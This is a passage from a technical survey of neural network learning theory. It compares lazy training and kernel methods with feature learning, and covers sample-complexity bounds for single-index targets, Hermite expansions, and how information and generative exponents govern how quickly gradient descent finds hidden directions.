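The squared error is a convex function of the distribution, but this doesn't restore the guarantee of linear regression, because gradient descent can only move particles continuously. It may still get stuck because it can't remove weight from one region and put it in a distant one, as a general convex method could. Mei and colleagues prove that a version of gradient descent with added noise and a penalty on large weights converges close to the optimum in a number of steps that doesn't depend on m.

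### Deeper networks and the maximal-update parameterization

In a deep network, each layer has its own initial scale and learning rate, so there are many ways to take the width n to infinity. In *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks*, Yang and Hu (2020) classify all schemes in which these quantities are powers of n. They keep only schemes that are stable, meaning that hidden values and outputs don't blow up, and nontrivial, meaning that the output changes during training. In the limit, either the last hidden layer's features change by order 1 or the output follows a fixed kernel, never both. The proof covers tanh and a smooth version of max(0, t), for a number of training steps that doesn't grow with n. The result also implies that the initial output must be zero in any feature-learning limit of this kind, as in the right-hand column of the table.

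The standard parameterization, the default in common software, gives each weight after the first layer an initial variance of 1/n, where n is the width of the layer below. Yang and Hu show that at stable learning rates, which are at most of order 1/n, this parameterization is in the kernel class. Their alternative, the maximal-update parameterization (μP), starts the output weights at order 1/n instead of 1/√n and uses learning rates of order n for the first layer, 1 for the layers in between and 1/n for the output layer. With one hidden layer, μP is equivalent to the mean-field scaling. *Training Integrable Parameterizations of Deep Neural Networks in the Infinite-Width Limit* (2021) explains that μP is maximal in the sense that every layer learns features and raising any layer's multiplier further would make the hidden values or their changes diverge.

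Yang and Hu's conclusion about the standard parameterization depends on the requirement that outputs stay bounded. *On the Surprising Effectiveness of Large Learning Rates under Standard Width Scaling* (2025) drops this requirement for networks trained with cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification. The gradient of this loss depends on the outputs only through predicted probabilities, which can't exceed 1, so training can remain stable even while the outputs diverge. At learning rates of order 1/√n, the standard parameterization then learns features at infinite width. Whether it is lazy therefore depends partly on the loss function.

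### Measuring how far the features move

Yang and Hu measure how the features change using the feature kernel Fₜ(x, x′) = hₜ(x)·hₜ(x′)/n, where hₜ(x) is the vector of last-layer hidden values after t steps. The distance the weights move is a less suitable measure, because a weight can change without making the features more useful. Ridge regression uses only the inner products of its features, so if training merely rotated the vectors hₜ(x), it would make the same predictions after training as before. Yang and Hu prove that, in the limits they classify, the last-layer features change by order 1 exactly when the feature kernel does, so an order-1 change can't be merely a rotation.

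One can test a finite network for lazy training by computing its feature kernel or tangent kernel on a sample of inputs before and after training, then dividing the size of the change by the size of the original kernel. A ratio near zero indicates lazy training. For networks built from max(0, t) units, Chizat and colleagues use a measure that takes less computation, the share of units that are on for the same inputs after training as before. This share averaged 100% in image classifiers that they had deliberately made lazy. Those classifiers were also far less accurate than the same networks trained normally. *Spectral Dynamics in Deep Networks* (2026) tracks the transition from lazy training to feature learning through the spectra of the weight matrices, using the shape of the main bulk and the appearance of isolated outliers.

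None of these measures has a natural cut-off. The sharp division into two classes holds only at infinite width, and real networks fall between the two. A large change in the kernel also doesn't show that the kernel improved.

A network can learn features and still end up as a kernel predictor. *Adaptive kernel predictors from feature-learning infinite limits of neural networks* (Lauditi, Bordelon and Pehlevan, 2025) derives such predictors for two kinds of feature-learning limit. These kernels depend on the training labels, so the lower bounds for fixed features don't apply.

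### What a lazy network can pass on

People often train a network on one task, then fit a new output layer on its hidden features for a second task with less data. If the first network was strictly lazy, its feature kernel is the same as at initialization, so the new output layer makes the same predictions as it would on an untrained network, and the first round of training doesn't help. Yang and Hu show that, in the tangent-kernel limit, it also doesn't help if the second round trains all the layers or replaces the output layer with a whole new network.

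They tested this on Word2Vec, which learns vectors that represent words. In the tangent-kernel limit, the vectors for US cities and states looked essentially random. In the feature-learning limit, cities and states formed separate groups. This limit also did better on word analogies than the tangent-kernel limit or finite-width networks.

If the second task keeps the old output layer, a lazy network can transfer the function it has fitted, but it still transfers no learned features. It starts from the old predictions and uses the old kernel to correct their errors. This helps when the new labels resemble the old ones, but it can also hurt. Suppose the second task has the same inputs with every label's sign flipped. A network that fitted the first task perfectly starts with four times the squared error of one that outputs zero everywhere, even though the same features would help with both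 tasks.

Lazy training can still be useful for a second task if the first stage learned features. *Transfer Learning in Infinite Width Feature Learning Networks* (2025) gives each stage its own richness parameter, where zero means lazy, and calls a lazy second stage fine-tuning. The tangent features in that stage come from the weights trained in the first stage, so they can reflect the first task's labels. Simon and colleagues cite evidence that fine-tuning of language models is close to linear in this sense.

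### When width and data grow together

In the limits so far, the width goes to infinity while the number of examples, N, stays fixed. Real networks are usually not wide compared with the size of their training sets. Helias, Lindner and colleagues (2026), in *Lecture notes*, attribute the simplicity of the lazy limits to keeping N fixed as the width grows. They show that features adapt when N and the width grow in proportion, even under the standard 1/√m scaling. Their analysis uses Bayesian neural networks, whose weights are drawn from a probability distribution given the training data rather than found by gradient descent.

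The adaptation can be quite limited. According to *Kernel Renormalization in Bayesian Deep Neural Networks* (Baglioni, Keup and colleagues, 2026), earlier work found that in a fully connected network with one hidden layer and one output, the data only multiply the original kernel by a single number Q. Ridge regression with kernel QK and penalty λ gives the same predictions as kernel K with penalty λ/Q. So on average, such a network makes the same predictions as the fixed kernel with a better-tuned penalty, which is a weak form of feature learning.

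Baglioni and colleagues propose an approximate theory for deeper networks, in which at most one number per hidden layer describes the adaptation. Its predictions agreed well with simulations of networks with about ten layers and about a thousand training examples, but discrepancies appeared when the depth and the data set were both large. In convolutional networks, the theory rescales different local parts of the kernel separately, so the data can also change the kernel's shape. The theory also covers the mean-field scaling. According to the theory, generalization improves there mostly because the sampled networks vary less randomly from one another, not because their average prediction changes strongly.

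Whether feature learning is visible in this limit also depends on the quantity measured. *Microscopic and collective signatures of feature learning in neural networks* (2025) finds that for one hidden layer, the variances and covariances of the features match those in the infinite-width limit, where features are not learned, up to corrections of order one over the width for any pair of examples. But the number of examples grows with the width, so quantities that combine many of these corrections can still change clearly.

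Training time also matters. *Mesoscopic learning dynamics of extensive-width neural networks* (Zhou, Barbier and Goldt, 2026) studies two-layer networks in which the number of hidden units k grows in proportion to the input dimension d. The output is scaled by 1/√k, the output weights stay fixed, and the labels come from a random target network of the same size. Each gradient step uses one fresh example. At first, the network learns only the linear and quadratic parts of the target, and each hidden unit's overlap with any target unit is small, at most of order 1/√d. Much later, individual hidden units begin to align strongly with individual target units.

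Zhou and colleagues estimate that this takes on the order of kʳ/(log k)ʳ⁻² examples, where r is the lowest degree above two in the expansion of s in Hermite polynomials, which are orthogonal under a Gaussian distribution. For tanh, r is 3, so the number of examples exceeds the number of weights, which is of order k², by a factor of about k/log k. For max(0, t), r is 4, and even more examples are needed. A network that looks lazy after a short run may therefore learn features if it is trained long enough. Yang and Hu's result for the 1/√m scaling doesn't rule this out, because it holds the number of steps fixed while the width grows.

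## What fixed features pay when the target depends on few directions

A single-index target depends on the input x only through one weighted sum of its coordinates: f(x) = g(u·x) for some unit vector u and some function g of one variable. A multi-index target depends on x through a few such sums. Someone who knew u could fit a curve in the single variable u·x and ignore the other d − 1 directions, but a feature map chosen before seeing any labels has to work for every possible u.

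The natural choice is then a kernel that treats all directions alike, meaning that rotating both inputs in the same way leaves K(x, x′) unchanged. The Gaussian and polynomial kernels have this property. So does the tangent kernel of a fully connected network of any depth, if its initial weights are independent Gaussians with the same variance within each layer. With such a kernel, the number of examples needed depends on the target's polynomial degree, and it hardly matters that the target uses only one direction.

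### Splitting the target by degree

Let the coordinates of x be independent standard Gaussians. In high dimension, this is nearly the same as drawing x uniformly from the sphere of radius √d. The sum u·x then behaves like a single standard Gaussian variable G, and the natural building blocks for g are the orthogonal Hermite polynomials. The first few are He₁(t) = t, He₂(t) = t² − 1, He₃(t) = t³ − 3t and He₄(t) = t⁴ − 6t² + 3. The average of He_k(G)² is k!, so

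g(t) = Σ_k (μ_k/k!) He_k(t), where μ_k is the average of g(G) He_k(G).

The variance of the target is the sum of μ_k²/k! over k ≥ 1, which splits it into one part for each degree.

The correlation between He_k(u·x) and He_k(w·x) is (u·w)ᵏ for unit vectors u and w. For a random w, (u·w)² is about 1/d, so the degree-k parts of a random feature s(w·x) and the target have a squared correlation of order d⁻ᵏ. Higher degrees are therefore much harder for random features to capture. Misiakiewicz (2022) explains the gap between networks and kernel methods similarly in the talk *When do neural networks outperform kernel methods?*, noting that random inner weights barely correlate with any one direction, while a network can learn weights that do.

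### Why degree k takes about dᵏ examples

The counting argument limits how much of a target the N-dimensional space of a kernel method can capture, on average over a class of targets. Rotational symmetry turns this into a limit for each target.

Let B(d, k) be the number of independent polynomials of degree k on the sphere, after removing everything that lower degrees can express. The formula is

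B(d, k) = ((2k + d − 2)/k) · (k + d − 3 choose k − 1),

which is close to dᵏ/k! when d is large. For d = 100, it gives 100, 5,049, 171,600 and 4,416,225 for degrees 1 to 4. If the training inputs are uniform on the sphere, no orientation of the N-dimensional space is more likely than any other. Averaged over the draw of the inputs, the space therefore captures the same share c_k of every function of pure degree k. Adding up the shares over an orthonormal basis, as in the counting argument, gives

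Σ_k c_k B(d, k) ≤ N.

So c_k is at most N/B(d, k), and the expected error is at least the sum over degrees of (1 − N/B(d, k)) times the variance at that degree, leaving out any negative terms. This bound is the same for a polynomial in one direction as for one that uses all d, if both have the same variance at each degree.

Ghorbani, Mei and colleagues (2020), in *Linearized two-layers neural networks in high dimension*, prove a sharper version. When N lies between d^ℓ and d^(ℓ+1), with a small margin at each end, the error of any rotation-invariant kernel method is, with high probability, at least about the variance of the target above degree ℓ. Kernel ridge regression achieves this error if the kernel gives enough weight to the degrees up to ℓ and the penalty is below a certain threshold. The penalty can even be so small that the predictor nearly passes through noisy labels. As N grows,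 the error therefore falls in steps, one near each whole-number power of d.

Adding layers doesn't help, since the theorem covers tangent kernels of fully connected networks of any depth. On the target x₁³ − 3x₁, for example, none of these kernels does noticeably better than predicting zero until N gets close to d³.

The same steps appear when data are unlimited but the number of features is limited. With between d^ℓ and d^(ℓ+1) random hidden units, the best fit is the degree-ℓ part of the target. The tangent features of the hidden layer reach degree ℓ + 1 with the same number of units, but only because each unit has d of them. At equal p, Ghorbani and colleagues find that the two kinds of feature have the same approximation error. When the number of samples and the width are both finite and far enough apart, the smaller one sets the degree, according to a 2021 theorem that Misiakiewicz reports.

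These results are limits for large d, but the effect is also visible at moderate d. Ghorbani and colleagues fitted random features to a quadratic target, the sum of xᵢ² over half the coordinates minus the same sum over the other half, with d from 20 to 100. The random features predicted it no better than a constant. Tangent features learned this target but failed on the cubic target Σᵢ (xᵢ³ − 3xᵢ). When the inner weights pointed along the coordinate axes instead, least squares on the output weights did much better than a constant on the cubic, but choosing those axes required knowing the target.

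### One ReLU neuron in numbers

One simple single-index target is max(0, u·x), where max(0, t) is the ReLU function. A network with one hidden unit can represent this target exactly.

The average of max(0, G)² is 1/2 and the average of max(0, G) is 1/√(2π), so the variance of max(0, G) is 1/2 − 1/(2π), or 0.341. The linear coefficient is μ₁ = 1/2, and fitting the linear part subtracts 1/4 from this variance. The quadratic coefficient is μ₂ = 1/√(2π), and fitting the quadratic part subtracts a further 1/(4π), or 0.080. The cubic part is zero, because max(0, t) is t/2 plus the even function |t|/2. Fitting the degree 4 part subtracts 1/(48π), or 0.0066.

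| Highest degree fitted | Variance left | Share left | Independent polynomials of that degree, d = 100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.341 | 100% | 1 |
| 1 | 0.091 | 27% | 100 |
| 2 | 0.011 | 3.3% | 5,049 |
| 4 | 0.0046 | 1.4% | 4.4 million |
| 6 | 0.0026 | 0.8% | 1.6 billion |

Ghorbani and colleagues cite a guarantee that a single neuron trained by gradient descent has prediction error of order (d log d)/N once N exceeds a constant times d log d, under some technical conditions on s. The guarantee comes from *The Landscape of Empirical Risk for Non-convex Losses* (2016), which shows that with this much data the training error has the same simple shape as the error on unlimited data. Its experiments on a related classification model ran gradient descent from ten random points on each data set to check whether all ten runs ended in the same place.

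*Agnostic Learning of a Single Neuron with Gradient Descent* (2020) shows that ordinary gradient descent on a single neuron reaches a small error on new data, without assuming that a neuron generated the labels. This was not obvious, because early studies had found that the loss for even one neuron can have many bad local minima, and some researchers had turned to convex substitutes for that loss.

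At d = 100, d log d is about 460. With 460 examples, a rotation-invariant kernel can at best use 101 dimensions to fit the constant and linear parts of the target and the other 359 to fit 7% of the quadratic part, which leaves about a quarter of the variance unexplained. Learning the whole quadratic part takes at least 5,000 or so examples, about eleven times d log d, and reduces the unexplained share to 3.3%. Reducing it to 1.4% takes millions of examples.

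The size of the gap therefore depends on the accuracy required. For an error of 3%, the kernel needs more data by a factor of roughly d/log d, which may be practical. For smaller errors, the data needed rises very steeply. The variance left after degree k shrinks only like k^(−3/2), so reducing the error eightfold takes four times the degree, and the data needed grows like d raised to the degree. Targets with more of their variance at high degrees are harder for the kernel even at low accuracy.

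Once N is well above d, the data are enough to estimate u, because the kernel's own prediction contains a good estimate of the linear part, (u·x)/2. A second stage of fitting could then work with the single number u·x. Kernel ridge regression has no such stage, and its features stay spread over all directions.

### An exponential lower bound and its accuracy

Yehudai and Shamir (2019), in *On the Power and Limitations of Random Features for Understanding Neural Networks*, prove a lower bound that sounds much stronger. They consider r random features of the form fᵢ(Wx), where the rows of W are random unit vectors. This includes the hidden units of an untrained network of any depth. The target is a ReLU neuron max(0, w·x + b) with a weight vector of length d³ and an offset b of size at most 6d⁴ + 1. For some such b, and for every direction of w, a mean squared error of 1/50 or less requires

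r · (largest output weight) ≥ exp(cd)/(200d⁴)

with high probability, where c is a constant. Either the number of features or the size of the output weights must be exponential in d. A second theorem covers features of any form, including tangent features and kernels, but only guarantees that some w is hard.

The proof uses a zigzag function ψ, built by adding about 6d² ReLUs with alternating signs. If w has length d, ψ(w·x) oscillates many times over the typical range of inputs. Averaged over random directions of w, the squared correlation between ψ(w·x) and any fixed function of moderate size is exponentially small. A sum of r features can therefore match the zigzag only if r or the output weights are exponentially large. Features that fit each of the ReLUs closely enough would also fit their sum, so at least one of the ReLUs can't be fitted that closely unless r or the output weights are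 exponentially large.

"Closely enough" is a demanding condition. The errors on about 6d² ReLUs add up, so the proof needs each one to be tiny. Multiplying the neuron by d² rescales this error to 1/50 and increases the length of w from d to d³. (An earlier version of the paper mistakenly gave the length as d².) If the offset is near zero, a neuron with weights of length d³ has a variance of about 0.34d⁶. At d = 100, an error of 1/50 is about 6 parts in 10¹⁴ of that variance. Yehudai and Shamir remark that the length of w trades off against the required error.

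This agrees with the degree-by-degree picture. The variance remaining after degree k falls like k^(−3/2), so reducing the unexplained share to about d⁻⁶ takes degrees of order d⁴, and the number of independent polynomials is already exponential in d at degree d. Nearly perfect accuracy therefore requires exponentially many features, while a fixed percentage error requires a number that grows as a power of d.

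Ghorbani and colleagues note that neither analysis implies the other. Their lower bound uses feature weights of length 1, holds for any fixed target and puts no limit on the output weights. Yehudai and Shamir conjectured that the limit on output weights in their result could also be removed. In the conference version of their paper, they argue that exponentially large weights would be impractical anyway, since known guarantees for gradient descent require a number of steps that grows with the length of the solution.

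### Where networks gain nothing

Networks' advantage over kernels depends on the target having few relevant directions. Any method that must work for every polynomial of degree ℓ needs on the order of d^ℓ examples, so Misiakiewicz concludes that networks can't outperform kernels in this worst case.

If N is smaller than B(d, ℓ), some nonzero polynomial of pure degree ℓ is zero at all N training inputs. Adding it to the target changes no training label, so no learner can distinguish the two targets using the training data, even though scaling the polynomial can make them arbitrarily different. At d = 100, a general polynomial of degree 4 has more than four million free parameters, while a single-index one has 99 for the direction and five for the curve.

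The kernel fails on simple targets partly because it treats all directions alike. Someone who knows more about the target can build that knowledge into a fixed kernel. In an example from Misiakiewicz, the inputs have d entries of ±1 and the targets are sums of functions, each of q neighbouring entries. For degree ℓ, a standard kernel needs about d^ℓ examples, while a convolutional kernel, which compares patches of q entries, needs about dq^(ℓ−1). If the same function applies at every position and the kernel averages over positions, about q^(ℓ−1) are enough. With d = 1,000, q = 10 and ℓ = 3, the three kernels need about a billion, 100,000 and 100 examples, respectively.

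### When the inputs favour the relevant directions

So far the inputs have varied equally in all directions, but real inputs rarely do. Photographs vary mostly in their low spatial frequencies, the smooth large-scale patterns of light and dark, and their labels also depend mostly on these. In a 2020 follow-up, *When Do Neural Networks Outperform Kernel Methods?*, Ghorbani, Mei and colleagues study what happens to the barrier in this case.

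In their model, the target depends on d₀ signal coordinates, each with variance r², and the other d − d₀ coordinates are noise with variance 1. The signal is at least as strong as the noise, so r² ≥ 1. For rotation-invariant kernels, the earlier theorem still holds if an effective dimension

d_eff = max(d₀, d/r²)

replaces d. Fitting degree ℓ then takes about d_eff^ℓ examples.

We can see where the formula comes from by looking at a random feature s(w·x), where w has length 1 and each wⱼ² is about 1/d. One signal coordinate contributes r²/d to the variance of w·x. All the coordinates together contribute (d − d₀ + d₀r²)/d. The share of a single signal coordinate is therefore

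1/(d₀ + (d − d₀)/r²),

which is 1/d_eff up to a factor of about two. Strong signal coordinates dominate every random feature, so nobody has to go looking for them.

Ghorbani and colleagues simulated this model with d = 1,024 and d₀ = 16. If r² = 1, the effective dimension is 1,024, and learning the quadratic part of a target takes on the order of a million examples. If r² = 8, the effective dimension is 128, and about 16,000 examples are needed. If r² = 64, the effective dimension is 16, and only a few hundred are needed, as would be the case if the signal coordinates were known in advance. In the simulations, the kernel's error curves for different values of r² nearly coincided when plotted against log N/log d_eff.

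A network doesn't need strong signal coordinates to represent the target well. Ghorbani and colleagues show that the number of hidden units it needs depends on d₀ and not on r². This result is for the best available weights, which training may not find. In the simulations, the trained networks had much lower test errors than the kernel, but their errors also rose, more slowly, as the signal weakened. The theory did not explain this.

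Ghorbani and colleagues also tested the idea on Fashion-MNIST, a set of 60,000 small training images of clothing in ten classes. On the original images, a two-layer network, random features, tangent features and the corresponding kernels all had similar accuracy. They then added noise to the high frequencies of both training and test images, which makes the inputs vary more equally in all directions. All the methods lost accuracy, but the fixed-feature methods lost it much faster than the network. In a second test, they replaced the low frequencies with Gaussian noise of the same mean and covariance, so that only the high frequencies carried information about the label. The tangent kernels were again less accurate than the networks, both on Fashion-MNIST and, for a convolutional network, on the colour photographs of CIFAR-10. These tests support the explanation, though Ghorbani and colleagues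 call their model highly stylized and expect the hidden structure of real images to be nonlinear.

Unequal input variances help only if the target depends mainly on the high-variance directions. *Learning between the peaks* (Rizzi, Wortsman Zurich and Loureiro, 2026) studies inputs whose variance along the j-th principal direction is proportional to j^(−α), so there is no sharp boundary between signal and noise. An earlier paper on this setting, *Kernel ridge regression under power-law data* (2025), showed that for α below 1 and limited data, kernel ridge regression captures only the low-frequency part of the target. Rizzi and colleagues derive exact limits for polynomial kernels. For α below 1, the effective dimension is of order d^(1−α), and a degree-k target concentrated on the leading directions needs about d^(k(1−α)) examples, while one spread more evenly still needs about dᵏ.

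For single-index targets, the number of examples the kernel needs depends on the direction of u. With d = 10,000 and α = 1/2, a quadratic along the first principal direction requires on the order of 10,000 examples, and one along the last requires on the order of 100 million. On average, a random direction is no better than the last. The effective dimension stays bounded as d grows only when α exceeds 1, and then the kernel can also learn a target along a typical random direction.

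The single-index results depend on a conjecture that Hermite polynomials can replace the kernel's true eigenfunctions in the error calculation. *Predicting kernel regression learning curves from only raw data statistics* (2025) found that this substitution works well for several rotation-invariant kernels on real image data.

Unequal variances can also make it harder for networks to learn. *Gradient-Based Feature Learning under Structured Data* (2023) shows that, for single-index targets, gradient training that ignores the input covariance can fail to find u when the inputs have unusually large variance in one direction. Rescaling the gradient steps by the inverse covariance reduces the number of examples required by the paper's guarantee from slightly more than d³ to slightly more than d.

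## How gradient descent finds the relevant directions

Rotation-invariant kernels need on the order of dᵏ samples to learn the degree-k part of a single-index target. A network can learn it with far fewer by turning its hidden weights towards the hidden direction u. The gradient contains information about u from the first step, and with Gaussian inputs we can calculate exactly how much.

### The first step on a hidden weight

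Let the target be y = g(u·x), where the coordinates of x are independent standard Gaussians, and train the network f(x) = Σⱼ aⱼ s(wⱼ·x) on the squared error. Each wⱼ starts as a random vector of length 1. The hidden units start in cancelling pairs, as in Chizat and colleagues' analysis, so the error on each example is −y at first. With unlimited data, the first gradient step moves wⱼ by a multiple of

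aⱼ E[y s′(wⱼ·x) x],

where E is the average over inputs. For Gaussian x, integration by parts gives E[F(x) x] = E[∇F(x)], a result known as Stein's lemma. Taking F(x) = g(u·x) s′(wⱼ·x) gives

E[y s′(wⱼ·x) x] = u E[g′(u·x) s′(wⱼ·x)] + wⱼ E[g(u·x) s″(wⱼ·x)].

The step therefore has one component along u and one along wⱼ itself, and everything in the other d − 2 directions averages out.

To find the size of the component along u, let μₖ again be the average of g(G)Heₖ(G), let νₖ be the same average for s, and let ρ = u·wⱼ be the overlap between the hidden unit and the hidden direction. The coefficient of u is

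μ₁ν₁ + μ₂ν₂ρ + μ₃ν₃ρ²/2 + μ₄ν₄ρ³/6 + …

For a random wⱼ, ρ is about 1/√d, so each term is about √d times smaller than the one before. If g has a linear part, the first term dominates and pushes all units whose aⱼ has the same sign equally along u. For example, when g and s are both max(0, t), the coefficient is 1/4 + ρ/(2π) + …. If μ₁ = 0 but μ₂ ≠ 0, the push is proportional to ρ. Half the units then move further towards whichever of u and −u they are already closer to, which is enough to identify the line through u and −u.

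With N examples instead of unlimited data, the average also contains noise. Each example contributes a vector of length about √d, so the noise has length about √(d/N). The k-th term in the series has length about d^(−(k−1)/2), so it is larger than the noise once N exceeds about dᵏ. One step therefore finds u from about d examples if the target has a linear part, but needs about d² if the target's lowest-degree part is quadratic.

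Once wⱼ points mostly along u, the feature s(wⱼ·x + bⱼ) is nearly a function of u·x alone. Units with different offsets bⱼ bend at different values of u·x, and linear regression on these features fits the curve g. The number of units needed depends on g but not on d.

### A guarantee for polynomials in a few directions

Damian, Lee and Soltanolkotabi (2022), in *Neural Networks can Learn Representations with Gradient Descent*, turn this calculation into a theorem. Their target is a polynomial of degree ℓ in r unknown directions, with Gaussian inputs and noisy labels. The main assumption is that H, the target's matrix of second derivatives averaged over the inputs, has rank r, so that every relevant direction appears in the quadratic part of the target. With a single direction, this means μ₂ ≠ 0.

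The training procedure first subtracts the constant and linear parts from the labels. It takes one large gradient step on the hidden weights, with a weight-decay term that exactly cancels their initial values, and draws new random offsets. It then trains only the output weights, which amounts to ridge regression. After the large step, each wⱼ is a multiple of Hwⱼ plus smaller terms. The network is again a random-feature model, but its random directions now lie almost entirely in the r-dimensional relevant subspace. The requirement for fitting degree-ℓ terms is therefore about r^ℓ instead of d^ℓ.

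The full requirement is on the order of d²r + dr^ℓ examples and r^ℓ hidden units, up to logarithms and a factor that grows when the eigenvalues of H are very unequal. Kernels need about d^ℓ examples. With d = 1,000, r = 2 and ℓ = 4, these expressions come to about two million examples for the network and a trillion for kernels. The power of d in the network's bound stays at 2 however high the degree, because gradient descent finds the directions from the quadratic part, and the degree then affects only the power of r.

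The rank condition can't simply be dropped. The target Heₗ(u·x) with ℓ ≥ 3 has H = 0, and for such targets the paper derives a lower bound of about d^(ℓ/2) examples. The bound applies to correlational statistical query algorithms, which use the labels only through approximate averages of the form E[y h(x)]. Gradient descent on the squared error with fresh data is one such algorithm. Converting the error allowed in those averages into a number of examples is heuristic, because the proof allows adversarial errors, while sampling errors are random.

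Damian and his co-authors also tested the separation with d = 10, using a target that depended on only one direction, with half its variance at degree 2 and half at degree 4. The network's error above the noise level dropped to nearly zero, even with 100 hidden units. Random features and tangent features learned only the quadratic half, as the theory predicts, though ten dimensions is very few.

The same paper proves a transfer theorem. Suppose a network has learned its hidden weights from at least about d²r examples of one target, and a second target is a different polynomial of degree ℓ in the same directions. Refitting the output weights then takes about r^ℓ examples of the second target, independent of d. No method can do better in general, even if it knows the relevant subspace. In the experiment, the second target was He₃(u·x), which has no quadratic part from which to learn u. After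 pretraining on about d² examples of a target with a quadratic part, the network needed only a few new examples to make useful predictions. With little pretraining, it needed about d³ new examples. Pretraining does not reduce the number of new examples a lazy network needs in this way.

### Small and large first steps

How far the hidden weights move matters as well as the direction. In *High-dimensional Asymptotics of Feature Learning*, Ba, Erdogdu and colleagues (2022) study one gradient step on the hidden weights, followed by ridge regression on fresh data to fit the output weights. The targets are single-index functions with a nonzero linear part, and the number of examples, the number of hidden units m and the dimension d all grow in proportion. With so few examples, rotation-invariant kernels can learn only the linear part of a target.

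The first term of the series dominates, so all the hidden units move along nearly the same line. With a small learning rate, each unit gains an overlap with u of order 1/√d, about the same as it had by chance. Ba and colleagues prove, for odd s, that ridge regression on these features makes the same errors as regression on noisy linear functions of x. It does better than regression on the initial random features, but no better than the best linear predictor on the raw inputs. This remains true after any fixed number of such steps. The improvement over the initial features vanishes as the network becomes much wider than d.

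Raising the learning rate by a factor of √m gives many units an overlap of order 1, and their response to u·x becomes properly nonlinear. If g and s are both the error function, a smooth S-shaped curve, the test error is then of order d/N, which goes to zero as the number of examples per dimension grows. If both are tanh, the error also falls below the limit for kernels. This learning rate has the same scaling as the maximal-update parameterization. For some pairs of g and s, though, one step isn't enough, and Ba and colleagues expect that learning good features usually takes more than one step, even for single-index targets.

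### The search phase and the information exponent

The usual alternative is many small steps. Ben Arous, Gheissari and Jagannath (2020), in *Online stochastic gradient descent on non-convex losses from high-dimensional inference*, analyse a single unit g(w·x) trained by online stochastic gradient descent, which uses each example for one step and then discards it. The function g is known, so the learner only has to find u, and w is rescaled to length 1 after every step. The average squared error then depends on w only through ρ = u·w:

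E[(g(w·x) − g(u·x))²] = 2 Σₖ (μₖ²/k!)(1 − ρᵏ).

The information exponent of g is the smallest k ≥ 1 with μₖ ≠ 0. Near ρ = 0, the slope of the error is proportional to ρᵏ⁻¹, so a step of size δ raises ρ by about (δ/d)ρᵏ⁻¹. If k = 1, this increase is constant, and ρ becomes large after about d/δ steps. If k = 2, ρ grows exponentially from its starting value of 1/√d and becomes large after about (d/δ) log d steps. If k ≥ 3, the early increases are so small that ρ takes about (d/δ)d^((k−2)/2) steps to become large.

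Noise limits the step size δ. Over N steps, the random errors in ρ add up to about δ√N/d. If this total is much larger than the initial overlap of about 1/√d, it hides the overlap, so δ can be at most about √(d/N). Substituting this limit into the formula for the number of steps and solving for N gives N ≈ dᵏ⁻¹. Ben Arous and colleagues prove that this many examples are necessary and sufficient for k ≥ 3, up to logarithmic factors.

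A small change to the target can greatly change how many examples gradient descent needs. The function x³ has a linear part, since μ₁ = 3, so its information exponent is 1 and somewhat more than d examples are enough. Subtracting 3x removes that part and leaves He₃, which has exponent 3 and requires about d² examples. This is still fewer than the d³ that a kernel needs.

The initial search uses almost all the examples whenever k ≥ 2. In simulations with d = 3,000, runs on x³ − 3x from a random start used 90 million examples, most of them to reach a noticeable overlap. When the overlap started at 0.5, however, 1.5 million examples were enough, as they were for x². The final descent takes a number of examples proportional to d for every g the theorem covers.

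The exponent describes behavior at large d, and it depends on coefficients being exactly zero. For example, the target x³ − 2.99x has exponent 1, but at d = 3,000 its linear part initially pushes ρ about 60 times more weakly than its cubic part. The assumption that the learner knows g also matters. Ben Arous and colleagues point out that if the target is x² − 1 and the unit is linear, the average error is flat in w and the search never ends.

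### Transforming the labels

The information exponent measures the difficulty for methods that only correlate labels with functions of x. Transforming the labels first can make the problem much easier. One example is y = z³ − 3z, where z = u·x. Since y − 2 = (z − 2)(z + 1)², y is above 2 exactly when z is, and by symmetry y is below −2 exactly when z is. We can replace each label with 1 if it is above 2, −1 if it is below −2, and 0 otherwise. The new labels have a linear coefficient of 0.108, so their information exponent is 1. Averaging the new label times x over 40d examples (120,000 when d = 3,000) gives a vector whose overlap with u is about 0.95.

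*Computational-Statistical Gaps in Gaussian Single-Index Models* (Damian, Pillaud-Vivien and colleagues, 2024) defines the generative exponent k* as the smallest information exponent that any transformation of the labels can achieve. Equivalently, k* is the smallest k ≥ 1 for which knowing y changes the average of Heₖ(z), where z = u·x. It is never larger than the information exponent and can be much smaller. For polynomials, k* is 2 if the polynomial is even and 1 otherwise. If y = ξz, where ξ is independent Gaussian noise, the average label is zero at every x, so the information exponent is infinite. But the average of y² at each x is z², so k* = 2.

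The 2024 paper gives an efficient algorithm that finds u from about d^(k*/2) examples, or about d if that is larger. For k* > 2, it also proves that statistical query algorithms, which may use approximate averages of any function of x and y, can't succeed with fewer. A second lower bound covers all polynomial-time algorithms but depends on a conjecture about low-degree polynomials. Brute-force search over directions needs only about d examples for any k*, so the obstacle is computation. Neither lower bound applies to some noiseless problems with periodic g, which lattice-based algorithms can solve from fewer examples.

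For three targets, the costs compare as follows, ignoring logarithms.

| Examples needed | x³ | x³ − 3x | x²e^(−x²) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rotation-invariant kernel | d³ | d³ | at least d⁴ |
| Online gradient descent, squared error | d | d² | d³ |
| Best correlational method | d | d^(3/2) | d² |
| Best statistical query method | d | d | d² |

The last target has both exponents equal to 4, so no transformation of its labels helps. Damian and colleagues (2024) construct smooth targets with any generative exponent.

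Ordinary training can transform the labels without anyone designing the transformation. One way is through a loss such as the absolute error, whose gradient contains only the sign of the error, whereas the gradient of the squared error contains y. The other way is to use the same examples more than once. Suppose a step on (x, y) adds ηa y s′(w·x)x to w. When the same example is used again, w·x has increased by ηa y s′(w·x)|x|². Since |x|² is about d, a learning rate η of order 1/d makes this increase c·y, with c of order 1. The second gradient therefore contains y s′(w·x + c·y), which is nonlinear in y and whose expansion includes terms in y² and y³. For the target x³ − 3x, squaring the labels lowers the information exponent from 3 to 2, and cubing them lowers it to 1. A fresh example doesn't have this effect, because its inner product with earlier inputs is much smaller than d.

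Dandi, Troiani and colleagues (2024) showed that repeated gradients on one batch can do more than any correlational method, even with the squared error (as noted in Joshi, Misiakiewicz and Srebro, 2024, *On the Complexity of Learning Sparse Functions with Statistical and Gradient Queries*). Lee, Oko and colleagues (2024) proved that networks which reuse data learn single-index targets with k* of at most 2 from nearly d examples (as reported in Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025, *Neural Networks Learn Generic Multi-Index Models Near Information-Theoretic Limit*). That covers every polynomial, so the d² for x³ − 3x comes from using each example only once, not from a general limit on gradient descent.

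### Several directions

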